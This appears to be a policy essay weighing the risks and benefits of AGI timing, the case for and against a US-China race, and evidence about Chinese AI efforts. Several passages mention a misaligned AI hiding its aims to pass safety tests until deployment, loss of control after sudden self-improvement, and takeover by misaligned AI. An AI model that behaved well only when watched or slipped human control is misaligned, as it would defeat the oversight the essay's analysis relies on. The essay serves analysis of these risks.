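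### Discounting and risk aversion

People often care less about benefits in the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years that AGI might bring are worth as much as 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years that people can already expect are worth 18. The break-even risk in the first model then drops from 97% to 44%. Bostrom's 97% figure therefore depends on people valuing a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year.

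Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, which suggests that extra years become less valuable as a life gets longer. Using estimates from health economics, he assumes that doubling a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable, which makes the coin flip a bad bet.

His formulas give these waits for a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above:

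| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Make life after AGI twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Add risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |

These changes move the launch date a few years earlier or later, but none brings the risk at launch below 15%, which is enormous by the standards of any other technology. Only a different view of whose interests count, or much faster safety research, would lower it to 1%.

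### Moving fast, then pausing

So far, safety research has progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once AGI exists. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterward, they can examine the real system, run it under tight controls and use it to help with their research.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the risk falls very rapidly for the first weeks or months after AGI becomes available, and still quickly for about another year. Progress in reducing the risk then returns to its earlier pace for several years and finally becomes very slow, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. The best plan is usually to pause for a few months to a few years at the start of this period, before deploying the system widely. It is often also best to reach AGI sooner than planned. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift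 to harbor, slow to berth".

For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 20% and that safety research cuts it by 10% a year before AGI exists and by 70% in the year after. Waiting an extra year before building AGI would reduce the risk to 18%, while pausing for a year afterward would reduce it to 6%. Either delay means another year of deaths. But the advantage of pausing later depends on safety research speeding up once AGI exists, and Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect this but no measurements.

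Testing improves the plan, because a developer can launch early if the results are good and keep working if not. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. Such tests are good at catching very dangerous systems but poor at telling a fairly safe system from a moderately dangerous one. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 10% or an 80% risk. If it passes three tests and nothing else changes, the chance that it is the safer kind rises to 99%. If the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, three passes raise that chance to only 59%.

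Even this may be too optimistic, because a misaligned system that could tell it was being tested could behave well until deployment. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points to growing evidence that AI systems are starting to develop the situational awareness they would need to hide their aims.

A late pause also has to come at the right moment. Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, where grabbing too early hurts and grabbing too late is useless. Near-AGI systems may also make the world more dangerous during the pause, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. This is one reason Bostrom wants the pause to be short.

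He stresses that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He assumes that a single decision-maker can choose the launch date, so the models leave out the extra risk that rivals create and the difficulty of arranging a pause.

### What people want besides longer lives

Bostrom's calculations measure the length and quality of each person's own life. Häggström objects that most people care about much more than that. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most people to find even 1% absurd. He has no survey to support this, but it is hard to believe most people would accept the 15% to 25% risks in the table above.

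Many parents, for example, would give up years of their own lives to protect their children. Bostrom replies that concerns for family roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. But this reply covers only people who are already alive. Someone may also want future grandchildren, or want humanity to continue.

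Even a weak concern for later generations changes the best time to launch. In the simplified model, a person's chance of reaching safe AGI is highest, at 64%, if AGI is launched after nine years. Someone willing to accept a 57% chance could wait 20 years, which would cut the risk of extinction at launch from 20% to 7%.

Whether people really have such wishes is disputed. Critics of the paper point to rules on climate change and nuclear waste, which protect people decades or centuries from now. Bostrom has answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens and often leave large debts to the next generation. Both points are true, and they suggest that people care about future generations, though less than about themselves. In the simplified model, that much concern is enough to double the wait.

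Bostrom has also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics and studied it as one part of a more complex view. Häggström finds this evasive. He thinks readers will treat the paper as an argument for speed, and that Bostrom can then deflect criticism by saying he only calculated what one moral view implies. Bostrom has accepted that people may quote the paper carelessly. Careless quotation would not make the calculations wrong, but someone who cites them in favor of speed also has to defend the moral view behind them.

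The models also treat death as the worst possible result. AI could instead leave people alive under the permanent control of a cruel ruler or a system indifferent to their suffering. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

Another difficulty comes from adding up years of life across people. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the first model, it would then be worth killing 97% of all people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average lifespan would rise slightly. Most people would find that monstrous. Risking your own life for a longer one is different from killing others to extend a few lives, but the model uses the same calculation for both.

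Finally, people may be able to live much longer without AGI. Bostrom considers a case in which medicine is on course to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then be no worse for existing people than a delay of less than ten years is now, so it might be best to wait until AGI was very safe. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although it is the main alternative to launching early. He has replied that longevity research has progressed slowly, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, the case for hurrying would weaken as today's AI improved medicine.

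### Consent

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, however good the odds. Häggström argues that the same should apply to building superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Consent is especially hard to obtain because people's interests differ. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying each year. Under the simplified rule, with the risk starting at 50% and falling by 10% a year, that person should want to launch after about four years. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for decades. Bostrom notes that people who are poor, ill or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. He argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore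 move faster.

Delaying AGI to give the young more time would also do serious harm without consent, since sick and elderly people would die during a delay they never agreed to. A vote for delay would not remove that harm. But those people would die of causes that already exist, whereas an early launch would expose billions of others to a new danger. Most legal and medical ethics treats creating a danger as harder to justify than failing to remove one. Bostrom has suggested that the decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is which outcome to push for. That may be a good prediction, but it doesn't address objections to the process itself.

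### Economic growth against extinction

The person-affecting case for speed depends heavily on people living longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs faster growth against the chance of extinction to examine how much risk would be worth taking if AI mainly made people richer.

In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction then equals the gain from 10% growth. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption ($250,000 against $40,000), and the ratio rises as people get richer.

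How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists represent with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the best choice is to stop after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. Both results assume a yearly risk of 1%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start in either case. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the sharp change in the answer between them matters more than the exact results.

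With his second model, he asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking to raise growth permanently from 2% to 10% a year. He also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100.

| How quickly extra money loses value | Highest acceptable risk with faster growth only | With faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
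| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Many economists prefer values of γ above 1, at which wealth alone justifies very little risk. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only to about 7%, because there is a limit to how much a person can enjoy wealth. Longer life has no such limit in the model, since it offsets the risk of death directly. On these figures, someone who expects AGI to bring fast growth but doubts that it will greatly extend life has no good reason to accept the risks in Bostrom's tables.

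Jones also finds that giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, it falls to 3% if AI does not lengthen lives but rises to 91% if it does. The higher figure seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, but Jones compares using AI with never using it, rather than with delaying it. Giving AI up would deprive every future generation of longer lives, while a delay would deprive only the generations that lived through it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research can still lower the risk.

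Houlden (2024), an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, tests both points. Jones's first model assumes the economy stops growing when people stop using AI. When Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, because people have less to gain from it. He also considers a six-month pause that permanently reduces the yearly risk by 5% or 10%. In most of his cases, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it postpones very fast growth. It helps when extra money loses value slowly as people get richer and either the pause achieves the larger reduction or people discount the future less. The largest gain is about 3% of the value of the future, and typical losses are around 0.4%.

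A 5% reduction in six months is roughly the same pace as the 10% a year in the timing example. No one knows whether safety research actually progresses that fast, or whether it would keep that pace if developers paused.

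## Should a country try to reach AGI before its rivals?

In Bostrom's models, a single decision-maker chooses when to launch AGI. No country has that freedom if others can build AGI too. According to the rivalry claim, a country that would prefer to wait may still have to hurry, because a rival could use AGI to dominate it.

### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case for trying to reach AGI first in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a country two years ahead would have weapons at least 20 years more advanced than its rival's.

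He uses the Gulf War of 1991 as an example of what such a gap can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, guided weapons and stealth. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people in the war, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

Aschenbrenner thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the loser of the race. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. An authoritarian government with this power could conquer other countries and make its rule at home permanent, since robot police would not rebel.

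He also argues that a lead makes AGI safer. Developers may need to stop for six months at a critical moment to check that they can control their systems, and they could do so without falling behind if they had a two-year lead but not a two-month one. Once the United States was certain to win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to give it a share of the benefits if China accepted rules on safety and proliferation.

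Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could work before then. When two countries have thousands of nuclear weapons each, neither gains much by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheats could win outright.

Amodei has made a similar case. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and his hope for an "eternal 1991". In 1991 the Soviet Union collapsed, leaving the United States without an equal rival.

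### Four assumptions

This reasoning depends on four assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify: AGI is feasible soon, being first brings a decisive strategic advantage, it matters greatly who gains that advantage, and rivals are racing or soon will be. Supporters of the second assumption expect AGI to automate most work and speed up research, which would turn an economic and technological lead into a military one. The third assumption can hold even if the rival is not a dictatorship, because any opponent with such power would threaten a country's security.

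These assumptions concern a country's own interests. Someone who thinks the United States has a moral duty to win also has to show that its victory would be better for the world.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would be a mistake even if all four were true. They also doubt that the winner would dominate and that other countries are racing.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a problem of trust

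They represent the racers' view with the payoffs below. In each cell, the first number is the country's payoff and the second is its rival's. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Country races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, racing raises the country's payoff from 3 to 4. If the rival races, racing raises it from 0 to 2. The country should therefore race regardless of what its rival does. The rival can reason the same way, so both race and get 2, when each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

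Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because they think it is more dangerous than its supporters admit. This makes the race worse but no easier to avoid, since 1 is still better than 0. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring domination, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries can reduce the dangers by cooperating.

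| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Country races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two countries' combined payoff is now lowest when both race. Each should hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but should race if it expects the other to race, because holding back alone leaves it with a payoff of 0.

With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman use similar payoffs but value mutual restraint at 10 and racing alone at 2, which lowers the required chance to one in nine. They conclude that countries could cooperate even if they could only check on each other imperfectly. That conclusion depends on mutual restraint being far better than racing, and the numbers in both papers are only illustrations.

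### How dangerous does AGI have to be?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, calculates each country's payoffs from the risk of catastrophe. In its model, the first country to build superintelligence wins if the system is aligned; otherwise, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Two countries that race have equal chances of being first. If neither builds it, nothing changes.

Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint if the risk of catastrophe is greater than:

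W / (W + D)

Here W is how good winning would be and D is how bad a catastrophe would be. If they are equal, the risk has to exceed 50%. If D is nine times W, the risk has to exceed only 10%, and if D is 99 times W, it has to exceed only 1%.

The formula does not include the harm of losing to a rival, so fear of China cannot turn a problem of trust back into a prisoner's dilemma. It does increase the trust required. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to hold back too. If losing to a dictatorship is as bad as a catastrophe, the figure rises to 80%.

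The result also depends on what leaders hope to gain. If they want the very long lives in Bostrom's first model, they should prefer restraint only when the risk exceeds his 97% threshold. But a country that pauses for a few years gives up much less than one that never builds superintelligence, so even a modest reduction in risk could justify a pause.

### Would the first country dominate the others?

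Aschenbrenner's most dramatic comparisons are between a country that has superintelligence and one that doesn't, but in a close race, the loser would have AI almost as good as the winner's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI could defeat a country using today's systems, but this doesn't mean each new generation could defeat the one before. If AI improved through numbered levels, dominating a country with level 15 AI might require level 30, not just level 16.

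Such a large lead would be hard to gain. A country that is behind can train its models on the leader's outputs, or steal the leader's models. In 2025, experts generally rated AI companies' computer security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can keep out the best-equipped governments. Aschenbrenner, too, worries about theft, and wants laboratories to tighten their security before they lose America's lead. A country that is behind can also sabotage or bomb data centers.

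His best reply is that recursive self-improvement could make even a short lead decisive, because a few months might separate AI that matches people from AI that far surpasses them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that people are also most likely to lose control when AI improves that quickly, in which case no country would dominate. This makes winning less attractive, but a lucky country could still keep control and dominate.

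In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence. An attacker could not test a disarming strike under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. Even a strike that destroyed 99% of 300 warheads would leave three, enough to destroy three cities.

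Fearon's argument is convincing for weapons that people can already imagine, but less reliable for superintelligence, which might invent something nobody has thought of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares people who speculate about what it might invent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

### Could a race start a war?

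Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that leaders who expect a rival to be able to destroy their nuclear weapons soon may attack first, even if that expectation is wrong.

AI could make nuclear crises more dangerous even before AGI arrives. Better surveillance could reveal where submarines and missiles are, which would encourage their owners to keep them ready for launch at the first warning. Drone attacks could do great damage without clearly crossing the line into nuclear war, so neither side would know when the other might escalate. Faster military decisions would leave less time to call the other side and find out that an alarm was false. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race adds to these dangers by raising tensions and leaving less time to negotiate.

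Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do. They would then have no reason to race, so the country would have no reason to race against them.
- It can keep its project secret. This is unlikely, because rivals can observe large data centers, their electricity use and their supply chains.
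- Its rivals think they can win. The race would then be too close to leave time for safety.

A serious problem with Aschenbrenner's plan is that the two-year lead that would give America time to work on safety would also give China the strongest reason to attack. He proposes offering China a deal before it becomes desperate. But China would have to rely on a promise from a country that could soon break it without fear of punishment.

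Rendall and colleagues are less certain that a race would lead to war. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop work that looks harmless. This could change if AI visibly began to improve itself very quickly. A race would also raise the stakes in any crisis over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

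Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which countries cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Her argument supports openness more than speed, because a country that races has good reasons to hide its progress.

### Would the winner control what it had won?

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military lead, as the race assumes, losing control of it would be both more likely and more harmful. An AI system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the country that built it. It would probably have to improve very suddenly to provide such a lead, because rivals could respond to slower progress. A sudden jump would leave developers the least time to check whether their safety methods still worked. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss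 of control is.

The trap in the paper's title is that the qualities that would make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race more dangerous. Racing also makes safety tests much less useful, because developers are less able to stop when a system fails one.

Even a controllable system could endanger the country that owned it. An AI system that let the United States dominate China would also let whoever controlled it dominate other Americans. With an army of obedient machines, a president or chief executive would no longer need soldiers, who can refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

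That is a strong reason for citizens to oppose a race, but not for a leader who expects to be in control. A dictator might see absolute power at home as an advantage of winning. Katzke and Futerman's argument leaves out this difference because it treats each country as a single actor that wants to survive.

Solving alignment would not be enough to make winning safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five largely separate ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

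- Misaligned AI takes over.
- A person or group uses aligned AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society collapses.
- People gradually hand power to obedient AI systems because their competitors are doing the same.

Of the five outcomes, alignment directly prevents only a takeover by misaligned AI. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

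Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that countries racing to AGI assume they could control it and that it would make them more powerful. He thinks both assumptions are probably false, and that no human institution could reliably control superintelligence. If he is right, whoever built it first would gain nothing, and a country would have no reason to race even if its rival did.

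Aguirre's conclusion holds fully only if loss of control is certain. If there is some chance of keeping control, a country that fears its rival still has a reason to try. His argument is also weaker for AGI that only matches skilled people, because a government might control it well enough to use in weapons research.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose an alternative to racing, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each major power would threaten to disable any project close to building superintelligence, first with secret sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centers. If every government expected this response, none would gain by starting such a project.

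The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the principle that neither side will launch a nuclear attack if the other can still retaliate. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that this principle fails for AGI. If the first country to deploy AGI wins outright, its rival cannot retaliate. Each side would therefore want to deploy first, even if its system was unfinished and unsafe.

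This is a strong objection to any plan that relies on retaliation after a rival has won. *Superintelligence Strategy* instead proposes stopping the rival before it wins, so its plan fails only if governments cannot detect or disable a project in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think governments will eventually be unable to do so, because better chips and algorithms will let developers build advanced AI without enormous data centers.

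Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that stronger computer security could make sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving missiles as the only threat. A government might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training superintelligence there. They conclude that deterrence might buy time for safety research and diplomacy, but they are unsure whether it would be worth the risk of war.

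### If the rival will race anyway

The best reply from advocates of racing is that trust is irrelevant if the rival has already decided to race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race that is already under way. In the model, if a rival deploys an unsafe system, a country faces the same catastrophe whether or not it raced too, so its decision to race depends only on its chance of winning and not on the size of the catastrophe.

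Suppose that in the earlier example, with its 20% risk of catastrophe, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9. A country whose rival is certain to race can expect −2.6 if it holds back and −1.8 if it races. If the catastrophe is 100 times worse, the figures become −180.8 and −180. Racing is still better by 0.8, although both countries would be far better off if neither raced.

But the risk of catastrophe is irrelevant to the choice only if a second racer doesn't increase it. Suppose the risk is 15% when one country races and 20% when two do, because each hurries to beat the other. Holding back is then better if a catastrophe is more than 17 times as bad as winning is good, even if the rival is certain to race.

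Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing serves the national interest despite the danger to humanity. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, racing halves its chance of disaster.

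Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than domination might choose differently. If China also had a 10% chance of losing control, American restraint would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%. When discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. A permanent dictatorship could be almost as bad as extinction, but it would leave survivors, and its permanence is only a prediction.

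The problem remains even with a large lead, because the country behind may keep racing when the leader stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. In one version, the winner takes everything and both sides have a good idea of what it takes to build superintelligence. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0.

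According to their formulas, two evenly matched countries can sustain a pause if a catastrophe is worth about −1.6 or less. If one country has a 90% chance of winning, the weaker one can raise its chance from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses, so it will hold back only if a catastrophe is worth about −3.7 or less. A large lead gives the leader time to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but it can also make the rival more reckless.

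A lead helps only if the country that holds it uses it for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and they doubt that China was racing when they wrote in 2025. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. If the United States races, China may conclude that it has to race as well, so racing could create the threat it is meant to prevent. Aschenbrenner expects China to join once it sees what AI can do, whatever the United States does. If he is right, American restraint would do little to prevent a race.

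A country can also prepare for a rival's success without racing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI advances. Tan suggests that rivals agree in advance to share the winner's gains. Both approaches would make losing less harmful, so countries would need less trust in each other to hold back.

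## Is there a race to AGI, and what does calling it one change?

People who argue for racing assume that a rival is already racing or soon will be, and in Washington they nearly always mean China. China competes with the United States over AI, but a country can compete for chips, customers and military uses of AI without trying to build AGI first. The evidence for this broader competition is much stronger than the evidence that the two governments are racing to AGI.

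### What the two governments say they want

Neither country's main AI plan makes building AGI first a goal. The only document below that does is a commission's advice to Congress.

| Document | Main aims |
|---|---|
| China: New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | Make China a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| China: AI+ Initiative (2025) | Spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change |
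| China: 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) | Among many other goals, "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| US: National Security Commission on AI (2021) | Fund more research, raise Pentagon spending on AI fivefold and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment |
| US: US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2024) | Fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI |
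| US: AI Action Plan (2025) | Achieve "global dominance" by removing regulation, building data centers and exporting American technology |

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed every economy that adopted them, regardless of who invented them.

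Senior American officials have not agreed on AGI either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as the world running on American technology instead of China's, which the United States could achieve without building AGI.

A published plan would not reveal a secret program. But a state effort to build AGI would need to gather huge numbers of chips, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet shows the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

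Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues quote him. He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke also argue in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent. These sources therefore don't independently confirm one another, although anyone can check the published plans.

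### Money and computing power

By one comparison, China's spending looks small for a country trying to reach AGI first. Zhipu AI, one of its leading developers, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a larger commitment, the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $150 billion, for AI.

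By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items, so it is not a yearly AI budget. Even so, it is about 20 times the Bank of China's figure.

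The gap in computing power is also large. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used the size and number of its cooling units to work out how much electricity its computers could use. They then inferred which chips were probably inside from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales and their own estimates of when the buildings opened.

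They concluded that the site was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, which together match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is about 12% of Colossus 2.

A comparison of single sites could mislead if China had spread its chips across many smaller ones. But chip production also suggests that the United States is ahead. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Yet in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many Americans said China was the more advanced country in AI overall as said the United States was.

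American export controls helped create the gap, so it does not show how much China wants AGI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Without enough chips, a country that wanted AGI would look much like one that did not. What the Chinese government does with the country's existing chips is better evidence, and so far it has left them spread among many companies and uses.

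### Copying American models

Chinese developers partly make up for their shortage of chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In a 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), traces how the practice spread from such experiments into Chinese industry.

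*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

Chinese officials had already responded at talks in Chengdu in July, where they called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Later that month, China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports.

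The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither has published a measurement that would settle the question.

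Distillation is good evidence that Chinese companies want to catch up, but weak evidence that they are trying to reach AGI first. A company that learns from a rival's answers depends on the rival staying ahead, as the Shanghai researchers warned. Distillation also makes a lead harder to keep. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model only four months after o1 proved that the approach worked, even though OpenAI had revealed little about its methods.

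### What Chinese developers say about AGI

Some Chinese companies do want AGI, and DeepSeek is the clearest example. According to a leaked record of a May 2026 meeting with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company works only on the main path to AGI and treats its products as by-products. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek verified the record. DeepSeek has not officially confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

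Liang described a progression from reasoning to agents, then to models that keep learning as they work, AI that helps develop better AI, and finally robots. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports that he wants to cut the gap with the United States to six or even three months, using a fraction of the computing power. 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reports that he put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, with the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. That much computing power is about a quarter of the estimated capacity at Horinger.

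Liang sounds like he is in a race when he says that a few months can completely change the outcome for competing developers. But DeepSeek lets anyone download its strongest models, and he predicts that history will abandon whoever tries to keep AI's profits for themselves. A company seeking a decisive strategic advantage would keep its best model secret. The open releases don't guarantee that DeepSeek will keep releasing its best models, however, because a company has less to lose by publishing when it is behind than when it is ahead.

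Other Chinese researchers doubt that the American approach will lead to AGI at all. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, believe that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, a country that puts most of its money into ever larger language models may be working toward something other than AGI.

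### The case that the race is real

People who believe in the race can point to China's actions as well as its writings. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) reports that the national AI industry fund joined a DeepSeek funding round worth more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion, in June 2026. The state is therefore now funding a company whose stated purpose is AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons.

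Military rivalry is easier to document. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers have used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, goes further and describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for other countries.

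Intentions may also matter less than the direction of development. A company that builds better agents each year to win customers could reach AGI without declaring it a goal, especially if its agents take over AI research. Its government might then be in a race it had not planned to enter. This possibility justifies watching Chinese laboratories closely, but it is only weak support for treating today's contest as one that the first country to finish will win permanently.

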